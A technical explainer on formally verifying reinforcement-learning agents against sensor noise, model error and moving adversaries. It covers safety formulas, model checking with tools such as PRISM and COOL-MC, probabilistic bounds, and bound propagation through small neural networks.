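# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning agents under adversarial disturbances and moving adversaries

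## Reinforcement-learning agents, disturbances and formal guarantees

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent to make sequences of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used the method to play games, steer robots and cars, and run energy systems. In formal verification, which comes from another branch of computer science, practitioners specify precisely what a program must or must not do, then try to prove that every possible execution complies. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that these methods developed around complex software in safety-critical settings, and that roboticists have since extended them to neural-network controllers.

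Formal verification is applied to reinforcement learning because an agent can do well in thousands of test runs and still fail when somebody tampers with its sensors, the floor is slipperier than the simulated one, or another agent moves into its path. For example, a delivery robot may have to cross a room from the door to a charging dock while a second robot moves about. A formal guarantee of safety would require a proof that the two never collide.

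### Why a high average is not enough

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the room, a state consists of the positions and speeds of both robots, and an action is a command to the wheels. Sensors rarely reveal the whole state, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the partially observable version, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one in each state.

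The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E averages over everything that chance can do along the way.

Maximizing average return can favor unsafe behavior. Suppose that crossing the room quickly earns 100 points, but the quick route ends in a collision once in 10,000 crossings, and a collision scores −1,000. Without discounting, the quick route averages 99.89 points. A slower route that never collides and always earns 99 scores less, so training favors the route with collisions. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points reverses the ranking, but a route that collides once in 100,000 crossings would still average more than the safe one. García and Fernández (2015),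 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example from Heger (1994) in which two policies have nearly equal average returns, 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ, but their worst outcomes are 44 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. Training for expected return selects the first policy, which has the much lower worst outcome.

### The safety claim as a formula

A safety property is a precise statement that certain bad states never occur. Let U be the set of unsafe states, here all those in which the robots touch. Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states, and let D be the disturbance set, each member of which is a whole sequence of disturbances with one entry per time step. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the claim for an environment without disturbances. With them, it becomes:

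∀ s₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ (d₀, d₁, d₂, …) ∈ D, ∀ t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ U

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and each of the three does separate work.

"For every initial state" means that the delivery robot may start anywhere in, say, a half-metre square by the door, and the second robot anywhere in its own starting area. The formula covers all of these starting positions, while tests check only some of them. The proof does not apply to positions outside X₀, so if X₀ leaves out the doorway as a starting position for the second robot, the proof does not apply when that robot starts there.

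A guarantee "for every disturbance sequence" covers entire histories of disturbances. A range sensor might overestimate distance by 3 centimetres while the robot approaches an object, then underestimate it by 3 centimetres while the robot turns. Each error could be harmless alone, but together they could cause a failure, so checking one disturbance at a time is not enough.

A guarantee that holds "for every time t" has no time limit. Many proofs instead cover a fixed horizon, such as the 30 seconds that a crossing should take, and do not rule out a collision after that.

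A single counterexample, a combination of starting state, disturbance sequence and time that puts the robots in contact, refutes the claim. The formula also omits the goal, so a robot that never leaves the door may satisfy it. Specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, therefore often pair "always outside U" with "eventually at the dock". If the second robot can chase and ram the first, even standing still is unsafe, so D must limit what the second robot does or no policy will pass.

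### Five kinds of disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop: the observation, the action or the environment. Verification needs to divide environment disturbances further into pushes, uncertain probabilities and opponents, because each requires different mathematics. Together with observation and action disturbances, these make five kinds.

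Perturbed observations change what the agent senses but not the world itself. For example, the robot's rangefinder might report that the second robot is 1.05 metres away when the true distance is 1 metre. The usual disturbance set contains all readings in which each number is off by at most some ε, whether the error comes from noise or from an attacker. When an adversary picks the false reading at every step, the model is called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) places this framework among the main approaches to observation noise.

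An agent's actions can be perturbed between decision and execution, as when the policy commands half a metre per second and a worn motor delivers less. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) describes two types of action perturbation from earlier work, one in which an adversarial agent alters the main agent's actions and another in which abrupt interruptions occur with a fixed probability.

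Physical disturbances and model error affect the motion itself, as when someone bumps the robot or its load makes it heavier than the simulated one. Gu and colleagues separate external changes such as wind and friction from shifts in the robot's own dynamics, such as a change in a simulated torso's length from 0.3 to 0.5. For a proof, it matters at least as much whether the unknown quantity is constant. The robot's mass stays the same for the whole run, whereas a gust can differ at every step. A proof that lets the mass vary from step to step is still valid, but it also has to cover physically impossible cases and may fail because of them.

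Transition probabilities can themselves be uncertain. For example, a model may assume that a wheel slips on 2% of steps, while the true rate may be anywhere between 1% and 4%. García and Fernández call this parameter uncertainty, as distinct from inherent uncertainty, which remains even when every probability is known exactly. Under parameter uncertainty, the disturbance determines the probability distribution and the outcome is then drawn from it at random, so the natural guarantee is a bound on the probability of a collision.

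Moving adversaries are other agents whose motion can cause a collision or block the goal. Gu and colleagues treat them as part of the environment. One of their tasks adds a second robot arm that obstructs the first.

*Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) also lists disturbed rewards, which can corrupt training. A policy no longer uses rewards once training ends, so disturbing them does not affect whether a fixed policy is safe.

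### Scripted, learning and worst-case adversaries

A scripted adversary follows a rule that its designer fixed in advance. A learning adversary adapts to the agent, usually through reinforcement learning with a reward for hindering it. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) uses both in a small grid world. The analyst defines a worst-case adversary only by its physical limits, such as a top speed of one metre per second, and requires the agent to be safe against every sequence of moves within those limits.

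If a proof shows that the delivery robot never collides with a second robot that patrols along the far wall, D contains little more than that one patrol. A learning adversary will leave the wall as soon as waiting by the door causes more collisions, and the proof does not cover that behavior. A proof can instead cover the final policy of a learning adversary that has finished training, but that policy is still one fixed opponent. Training may have missed better attacks, and another run can produce a different policy. If the adversary keeps learning after deployment, the proof no longer covers its current policy.

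A worst-case guarantee covers both scripted and learning adversaries, provided they stay within the assumed limits. If the analysis assumes a top speed of one metre per second, the guarantee does not apply to even a simple scripted patrol moving at one and a half. Worst-case analysis is also pessimistic. In a narrow room with an equally fast pursuer, there may be no safe policy, even though no real cleaning robot would behave like a pursuer. Marzari and colleagues add that strategic opponents change both what the verification problem means and how tractable it is.

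Verification against a worst-case opponent can also either fix the agent's policy or let both sides choose their moves. If the policy is fixed, only the opponent optimizes, and the result shows whether that particular policy is safe. If both sides choose, the problem is a game, and its solution identifies the states from which some safe policy exists, although the trained policy may not be one of the safe ones.

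### One decision or a whole run

Single-decision verification checks the policy alone. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the task is to prove that x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle straight ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a small distance of the true one, and the proof must show that "forward" doesn't get the highest score for any of them.

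The proof does not use a model of the room, so an inaccurate model cannot invalidate it. Without a model, however, the proof also cannot establish what happens after the robot turns. The delivery robot might turn away correctly at each step and still end up in a corner with the second robot approaching. Marzari and colleagues make the general point that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors compound.

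Closed-loop verification analyzes the policy and its environment running together, and it addresses the formula directly. One common method, which Manganaris and colleagues call forward reachability, starts from X₀ and computes the set of states the system can reach after one step under any allowed disturbance, then the set after two steps, and so on, checking that no set touches U. Backward reachability starts from U and computes which states could lead there. Both methods require a model of the environment, given as equations or probabilities, and the result holds for the environment as modeled.

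### Absolute, probabilistic and statistical guarantees

An absolute guarantee, meaning that the safety formula holds without exception, requires a bounded disturbance set. Gaussian noise, one of the two default noise models in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, gives some probability to errors of any size, including one that hides the second robot completely. An analyst therefore has to truncate the noise to prove an absolute guarantee.

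A probabilistic guarantee permits violations up to a bound p, computed from a model that contains probabilities:

Pr(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ p

If the model also includes choices with no assigned probabilities, such as an opponent's moves, the bound must hold for the worst of those choices.

A statistical guarantee comes from running the agent many times and counting failures. It has the form "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below ε", and it assumes that the test runs are independent and that future runs come from the same distribution. Marzari and colleagues classify both this and the probability computed from a model as "probabilistic", but the two can fail for different reasons. A bound computed from a model can fail because the model is wrong, while a statistical bound can fail because the sample was unlucky or because conditions have changed since the tests.

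Testing by random sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing n safe runs in a row is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and pushing that below 5% takes about 3/ε runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives 1/ε as the minimum for meaningful confidence. In its example, a carmaker considers one crash to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The carmaker would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles to learn whether the car is worth deploying, and about 300 million without a crash for 95% confidence. These estimates don't cover an adversary, who has no reason to draw situations from the test distribution.

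### Sound, complete and over-approximate

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, a verifier checks whether an agent satisfies a property and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier returns "holds" only when the property holds. A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and returns "violated" only when there is a real violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Liu and colleagues also require termination, which means finishing after finitely many steps. A verifier with all three properties always returns the correct answer eventually.

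Verifying a neural network exactly can take a long time because the problem is NP-complete, and no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Most practical tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and possibly some that cannot. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) writes this as f̂(X) ⊇ f(X), where f(X) is the true set of outputs and f̂(X) is the computed one.

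Suppose the delivery robot's possible positions after ten seconds form an irregular blob, and the verifier draws a rectangle around it. If the rectangle stays clear of every place the second robot could be, so does the blob, and "holds" is a sound answer. If the rectangle overlaps one of those places, the overlap may lie entirely outside the blob, in which case the alarm is false. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) proves that its closed-loop verifier is sound even when the user interrupts it early, but complete only once the over-estimation error has shrunk to zero. The common remedy for false alarms is to split the input set into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

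Marzari and colleagues write that a policy violates its property when the computed output set lies entirely inside the unsafe region. This definition is too strict, because a single input that produces an unsafe output is already a violation. However, if the computed set only partly overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap doesn't show whether the policy violates the property.

### Other defences, and what evidence can show

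Three ways of dealing with disturbances are more common than formal proof. Adversarial training trains the agent while an attacker perturbs it or plays against it. Robust learning trains the agent for good worst-case performance over a set of possible environments or disturbances; *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects several definitions of this kind. Adversarial detection monitors the agent's inputs or behaviour for signs of an attack. The first two methods produce a different policy, possibly a much better one, but the safety formula for that policy still has to be proved. Detection adds a component to the system, and a proof would have to account for that component's mistakes.

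Several methods can provide evidence for or against an agent's safety. Model checking, an automatic and exhaustive search through a mathematical model, can determine whether a safety formula holds or compute the probability of a collision, but the result applies only to that model. Proofs by reachable sets or certificate functions (functions of the state whose checked conditions imply safety) can cover continuous positions and speeds, which no search could enumerate, if the equations of motion are right. Solving a game can identify the starting states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. Statistical methods can bound the failure rate with stated confidence, even for a real machine and without any equations, if the sampling assumptions hold.

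Attack experiments look for a counterexample to the formula. One successful attack in which the disturbance stays inside D refutes the claim. A failed attack, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, guarantees nothing, because the next attacker may search better. Records of deployed systems have an advantage over proofs about models because they come from the real environment. They can reveal disturbances that nobody thought to include in D, but only after they have happened.

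## Model checking a grid-world agent against a moving adversary

A small experiment by Nouwou Mindom and colleagues puts the delivery-robot problem into a form that a model checker can search exhaustively. An agent crosses a grid of 36 cells while an adversary tries to run into it. PRISM, a model checker for systems that behave partly at random, computes the probability that the agent arrives. One of their defences reduced collisions to about zero, but PRISM computed a zero probability that the same agent would reach its goal. These results measure different things, and neither proves that the agent avoids collisions.

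### The grid and its adversaries

The agent starts in the top-left cell, (0,0), and has to reach the bottom-right cell, (5,5), moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It loses 1 point for each move that ends short of the goal, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, collides or has taken 100 steps. The shortest route takes ten moves, so a perfect episode earns 91 points.

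There is no neural network here. The agent uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After a move that earns r and leads to s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is taken over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it takes a random one. In most of the experiments, the agent can also see the neighbouring cells and keeps a second table that penalizes stepping into the adversary. It consults this table whenever the adversary is next to it.

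Two of the three adversaries follow fixed routes. One patrols back and forth over the cells (5,4), (4,4) and (4,5), which include both cells from which the agent can enter the goal. The other extends this patrol to (3,5) and (3,4), so it spends less of its time next to the goal. The third adversary starts in the same corner as the agent and learns by Q-learning, receiving 100 points for every collision.

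Collision rates were averaged over 50 runs of 2,000 episodes each, counting only the last 100 episodes of each run. When the agent could not see its surroundings, it collided in 86% of episodes with the learning adversary, 40% with the three-cell patrol and 20% with the five-cell patrol. When it could see, the rates fell to 41% with the learning adversary, 7% with the three-cell patrol and 0% with the five-cell patrol. Letting the learning adversary see as well made little difference on average (39%), but the standard deviation was 35 percentage points, so the rate must have varied widely between runs.

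### Two defences

Reward shaping adds a bonus F to the ordinary reward to guide learning. The authors use the potential-based form, in which each state has a potential φ and

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

They cite a theorem by Ng and colleagues that such a shaping bonus never changes which policy is optimal. This is usually an advantage, but it is a drawback for safety if the best policy under the original rewards accepts some collisions, because that policy remains optimal after shaping.

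One version of the defence bases the potential φ on the distance to the goal in grid steps. The printed formula uses the distance itself, which would reward moving away from the goal, so the code presumably uses its negative. The other version multiplies the ordinary reward by the share of past visits to a cell that ended without a collision. The authors found that this record quickly becomes outdated because the learning adversary has moved by the next step.

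In the second defence, modified Q-learning, the agent takes the second-best action if the highest-valued one leads into the adversary's current cell. The rule doesn't apply to random exploratory moves, and it doesn't account for the cells the adversary could enter next.

All four agents in the table can see their neighbouring cells and face the learning adversary. The last three columns give PRISM's results.

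| Agent | Collision rate | Total reward | P1: certain to arrive | P2: arrives within 100 steps | P3: ever arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41% | −208,903 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping by distance | 5% | 45,240 | true | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shaping by collision record | 30% | −126,488 | false | 0 | 0 |
| Modified Q-learning | 0% | −200,477 | false | 0 | 0 |

Modified Q-learning averaged −100.2 points per episode over 2,000 episodes, almost exactly what an agent earns by wandering for 100 steps without reaching the goal. The paper describes the same behaviour, with the agent dodging the adversary at the expense of the goal.

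### What PRISM proved

PRISM takes a model and a property as inputs. The model here is a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for every move between them. The authors extracted it from the agent's Q-values over 100 episodes after training. Its states represent only the agent's 36 possible locations.

They wrote the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which puts a probability bound on a statement about whole runs. In PRISM's notation, F means "at some point", G means "always", and "=?" requests the probability itself:

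- P1: P≥1 [G F (agent = goal)]
- P2: P=? [F≤100 (agent = goal)]
- P3: P=? [F (agent = goal)]

All three concern reaching the goal, and none mentions a collision. The property that a safety engineer would want uses PCTL's "until" operator, U. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives it for a robot of just this kind:

P≥0.99 (¬collision U goal)

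Nouwou Mindom and colleagues could not have used their chain to check whether the agent reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99, because its states record only the agent's location, and identifying a collision also requires the adversary's. Adding the adversary's location would give 36 × 36 = 1,296 states, which is small for model-checking software.

The state leaves out the trained adversary, which therefore affects the chain only through the agent's average behaviour during those 100 episodes. The calculation is exact for that chain, but the chain averages over one trained adversary, so the result gives no bound for the other moves that adversary could make.

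There is also some reason to doubt that the chain reproduces the trained agent. With distance shaping, the agent averaged about 22.6 points per episode over training. An episode scores about −100 if the agent fails to reach the goal and at most 91 if it succeeds, so the agent must have reached the goal in roughly two episodes in three, unless the reported totals include the shaping bonus. For the chain, however, PRISM computes a 10% probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps.

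The authors conclude that none of the four scenarios is safe for the agent. That is a fair reading of the experiment as a whole, since collisions continued in three scenarios. For modified Q-learning, however, PRISM's zeros show only that the agent never arrives, not that it is unsafe.

### Three crossings

Suppose an agent must pass three crossings to reach its goal, and at each one an opponent steps into its path with probability 0.1, causing a collision that ends the run. The agent gets through all three with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, so it collides with probability 27.1%.

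This is a Markov chain, and a model checker finds the number by working backwards. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a collision, and 0 if s is not a collision and no steps remain. Otherwise

pₖ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. With one crossing left the result is 0.1. With two it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and with three 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271. For a property without a step limit, the checker solves a system of equations or iterates until the values settle.

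Now let the opponent decide when to step out. The model becomes a Markov decision process, and the calculation takes the worst of the opponent's moves b at every state:

pₖ(s) = max over b of Σ P(s, b, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′)

If the opponent can always block, the worst-case collision probability is 100%. The agent's policy is the same as before, and only the assumption about the opponent has changed. The model can also combine choice with chance. If the opponent can try to block at each of the three crossings but succeeds only half the time, the worst-case probability is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

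In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the choices in a decision process, but here its policy is fixed, so the opponent makes them.

An agent that never crosses has a 0% collision probability against any of these opponents, but it never reaches its destination. Modified Q-learning produced an agent close to this. The until property distinguishes such an agent from one that crosses. Against the random opponent, it holds with probability 72.9% for the agent that crosses and 0% for the agent that stays put.

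If the agent's choices are also left open, the model is a stochastic game. Suppose each crossing has two gates and the opponent can block one of them. If the opponent sees which gate the agent has picked before moving, it can always block that gate, and the agent never gets through. If both pick at the same moment, the agent can toss a coin at each crossing. It then passes each one with probability 1/2, and all three with probability 12.5%, whatever the opponent does. A fixed policy that always takes the left gate has a worst case of 0%. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) covers games with simultaneous moves and also finds that the best strategies generally have to be random.

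*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same progression for the probability of satisfying a safety property over a horizon of h steps. The chain induced by a policy has one such probability, a decision process has a minimum over all policies, and a game has a probability for each pair of strategies. A report that gives only "the probability of safety" does not specify which of these it is.

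### Neural policies and the number of states

The chain calculation works for a neural network as well as for a table of Q-values, because the model checker only needs to know which action the policy picks in each state. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) present a tool based on this idea. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC runs the network in every state that the policy can reach, adds only the successors of the chosen action, and passes the finished Markov chain to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. The network's size and architecture hardly matter, because the tool uses only its outputs.

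A taxi environment with 8,576 states shrinks to 252 under one trained policy. The tool built and checked the resulting chain in about five seconds, and computed that the probability of running out of fuel was 0.

On a frozen lake where the agent slips in two moves out of three, the tool found an 18% chance that a trained policy ends in the water. Gross gives 0.822 as the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy can achieve, so the remaining 18% is due to the slippery ice rather than a poor policy.

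Moving obstacles make model checking harder. Gross and colleagues also checked an agent that avoids two of them on a square grid. The agent and the two obstacles can occupy n⁶ combinations of cells on an n-by-n grid, and the Markov chains have exactly that many states, which is 1,000,000 on a 10-by-10 grid and 1,771,561 on an 11-by-11 grid. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, the smaller chain took 52 minutes to build and under 4 minutes to check, and the larger one took 65 minutes to build and 5 minutes to check. The check failed on a 12-by-12 grid, which has 2,985,984 states.

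This growth is called state explosion. Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states by the number of places it can be, so a third obstacle on the 10-by-10 grid would bring the count to about 100 million. Fixing the policy removes few states, because the obstacles wander over the whole grid whatever the agent does. The full decision process had 1,077,628 states, hardly more than the chain. Fixing the policy did cut the transitions from 119 million to 29 million, as expected when it keeps one action out of four, and that was enough to fit the problem in the memory available to Storm.

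These obstacles move at random with known probabilities, because a Markov chain allows only probabilistic transitions. The result is therefore the same kind of figure as the 27.1%, although here the state includes the obstacles' positions, so the checker can detect a collision. COOL-MC can, however, handle one kind of choice that has no assigned probabilities. If a sensor can't distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the policy would take at any of those levels and computes the best and worst cases.

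Later work has expanded the range of policies and applications more than the scale. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) covers policies that choose their actions at random. *COOL-MC* (2026) checks a neural network with three layers of 256 neurons that manages hospital stocks of blood platelets, and *COOL-MC* (2026) confirms that a policy for maintaining a network of bridges spends its budget conservatively.

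The models in Gross's experiments have at most 16,496 states, but one result shows why an exact check is useful. In that experiment, a language model writes the weights of a small network that drives a taxi, and the taxi must complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. A repair step raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The policy never reaches most states, so errors there are harmless, but a single wrong action on the route the taxi always takes is enough to break the requirement. After a further repair, guided by the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

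The same experiments show how narrow a verified property can be. All six networks written for two jobs completed both with probability 1, but when the episode continued to a third job, two of the six completed it with probability 0. The two-job property covers behavior only up to the second delivery.

### Continuous states and the price of abstraction

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) group the states of systems with continuous positions and speeds into boxes, with one interval per variable, and treat each box as a single abstract state. They split a box until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. Interval arithmetic then gives a new box containing every state the system could reach next.

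The analysis no longer tracks where in the box the system is, so the model checker assumes the system is in the worst piece of the box at every step. This worst-case choice is mathematically the same as the opponent's choice in the three crossings, but it represents the analyst's ignorance rather than another agent. The abstract model is a Markov decision process, and its maximum failure probability is a proven upper bound on the real system's failure probability.

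The experiments used two standard balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with a motor fault that executes each action twice with probability 0.2. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The analysis reached only 7 time steps, while training episodes could last 1,000. It required up to about 225,000 abstract states and 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 states and 30 minutes for the cart. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the failure bound was exactly zero.

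A probabilistic policy can give the same action different probabilities within one region. For example, the network might brake with probability 0.55 in one corner and 0.75 in another. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore label transitions with intervals of probability, which makes the abstraction an interval Markov decision process. They find the intervals by mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method that can encode the on-off behaviour of the network's neurons exactly. They split a region when its interval is wider than a chosen threshold.

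Their results show how strongly the bound depends on the analyst's settings. In the table, "merging" means the tool reuses an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it, which saves work but loses detail.

| Task and horizon | Region shape | Threshold | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
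| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.33 | no | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

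The three rows for the bouncing ball concern the same policy and starting region. The analysis with octagons proves that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the 0.63 in the first row is due entirely to over-approximation. Someone who ran only the setting that needs the least computation could not have known this. For the cruise controller, no setting brought the bound to zero, and the true failure probability could be anything up to 3.1%.

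A more flexible shape doesn't always help, either. On cruise control, polyhedra fitted to the policy's decision boundaries often gave worse bounds than octagons. The horizons in the table are mostly the longest the tool could reach in three hours.

In the cruise-control task, the car in front is a scripted adversary that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The bound no longer applies if that car brakes.

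Gross and colleagues point out that this kind of encoding limits which network architectures a tool can handle, whereas COOL-MC takes any network as it is. But COOL-MC needs a finite model. If the real system is continuous, someone has to round positions and speeds to a grid. The exact probability then holds only for the rounded model, unless they also prove that the rounding covers everything the real system can do.

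### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

If the analyst knows only that the blocking probability at each crossing lies between 0.05 and 0.2, an interval Markov decision process can represent this too. Here the interval describes uncertainty about the world, whereas Bacci and Parker used it to account for detail lost in an abstraction, but the mathematics is the same. With three crossings, the collision probability lies between 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%, and a robust guarantee must use the upper bound.

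The general model is the robust Markov decision process, which replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible distributions. He and Parker describe it as a game against "nature", a fictitious player who picks the worst distribution for the agent from the set. Nature's power depends on two assumptions. Its choices for each state and action may be separate, or they may be linked, as they would be if one worn wheel affected every manoeuvre. It may also have to keep its choices for the whole run, or be free to change them at each step. Treating every choice as separate makes the calculation tractable but the bound more pessimistic.

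When probabilities are given as intervals, nature's best move is easy to compute. Suppose a step can lead to a collision with probability 0.05 to 0.2, a delay with 0.1 to 0.5, or a clear path with 0.4 to 0.8. Nature first assigns each outcome its minimum, for a total of 0.55. It then assigns the remaining 0.45 to the worst outcomes first, raising the collision to its limit of 0.2 and the delay to 0.4. The model checker repeats this at every state until the values settle.

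*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm now handles interval models as well as ordinary and partially observable decision processes.

He and Parker's own contribution is to add a real opponent. In a zero-sum game, nature and the opponent have the same objective, so the analysis can merge them into one player. The resulting guarantee holds for every combination of the moving adversary's strategy and transition probabilities within the intervals. They proved that the result is the same whether nature commits before or after the players move, so the software can solve nature's problem once per step. In their tests with PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, these games took about as much effort to solve as games with exactly known probabilities.

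The method restricts how rare events can be modelled, because every transition must either be impossible or have a probability with a lower bound above zero. An analyst who thinks a blocked crossing may never happen, and so wants the interval from 0 to 0.2, has to raise the lower end slightly. The model also needs finitely many states. Solving the game yields the agent's best strategy, which may differ from the one its neural network has learned.

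One can also start with a verified property and search for the smallest change that would break it. Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis do this in *Adversarial Robustness of AI Agents Acting in Probabilistic Environments*, where an attacker alters the environment's transition probabilities. An engineer could use the size of that change to judge how wrong the model can be before the guarantee is lost. Their preliminary tool works on randomly generated decision processes and looks two time steps ahead.

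## Proofs about single decisions under observation noise

Single-decision verification needs no model of the environment, so it avoids the state explosion that limits model checking. Marzari and colleagues call its tools the most mature for verifying reinforcement-learning policies.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose the delivery robot measures how close the nearest obstacle is, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The reading straight ahead is x₁ and the reading to the side is x₂. The true values are 0.9 and 0.1, and each reading can be off by up to 0.1. The network may therefore receive any x₁ in [0.8, 1.0] together with any x₂ in [0, 0.2], and these ranges form a box X. The network has two neurons:

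h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The robot turns if "turn" scores higher than "forward", and the margin between the two scores is

m = h₁ − 3.25 h₂

With an obstacle this close ahead, driving forward is unsafe, so the proof has to show that m > 0 everywhere in the box.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so does h₁. The input to the other neuron, x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − 3.25 × 0.2 = −0.05 and at most 1.0.

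A verifier has proved the policy safe on X when the over-approximated output set f̂(X) misses the unsafe set B:

f̂(X) ∩ B = ∅

In the example, B contains all margins of zero or less, and the computed range [−0.05, 1.0] overlaps it, so the verdict is "unknown". The policy is actually safe, with a true minimum margin of 0.15 at x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.2. The computed lower bound is too low because the interval calculation combined the smallest h₁, which occurs at x₁ = 0.8, with the largest h₂, which occurs at x₁ = 1.0, although no single reading produces both.

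Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the box and bounding each piece separately. Suppose the verifier splits x₁ at 0.9. Where x₁ is at most 0.9, h₂ is at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.325 = 0.275. In the other piece, h₁ is at least 0.7, so the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. Both bounds are positive and the pieces cover the box, so the proof is complete. If a piece were inconclusive, the verifier would split it again. Most verifiers also test individual readings, because a single one with m ≤ 0 proves a violation.

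Linear bound propagation gets a tighter result by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so

h₂ ≤ 0.5 (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

The other neuron equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, because its input is never negative in this box. Substituting both into the margin gives

m ≥ 1.3 − 0.625 x₁ − 2.625 x₂

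The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.15, at x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.2, which proves safety without any split. The bound matches the true minimum only because the line touches the ReLU at that corner. In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next, so the verifier usually has to split as well.

Splitting inputs takes much more computation when there are many of them. Halving each input once produces 4 pieces for two readings, 131,072 for a robot with 17 inputs, and a 925-digit number for a small colour image with 3,072 values. Verifiers therefore tend to split on neurons when there are many inputs. One branch assumes that the input to h₂ is negative and the other that it is positive, and in each branch the neuron becomes a linear function.

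### Exact solving and the ACAS Xu networks

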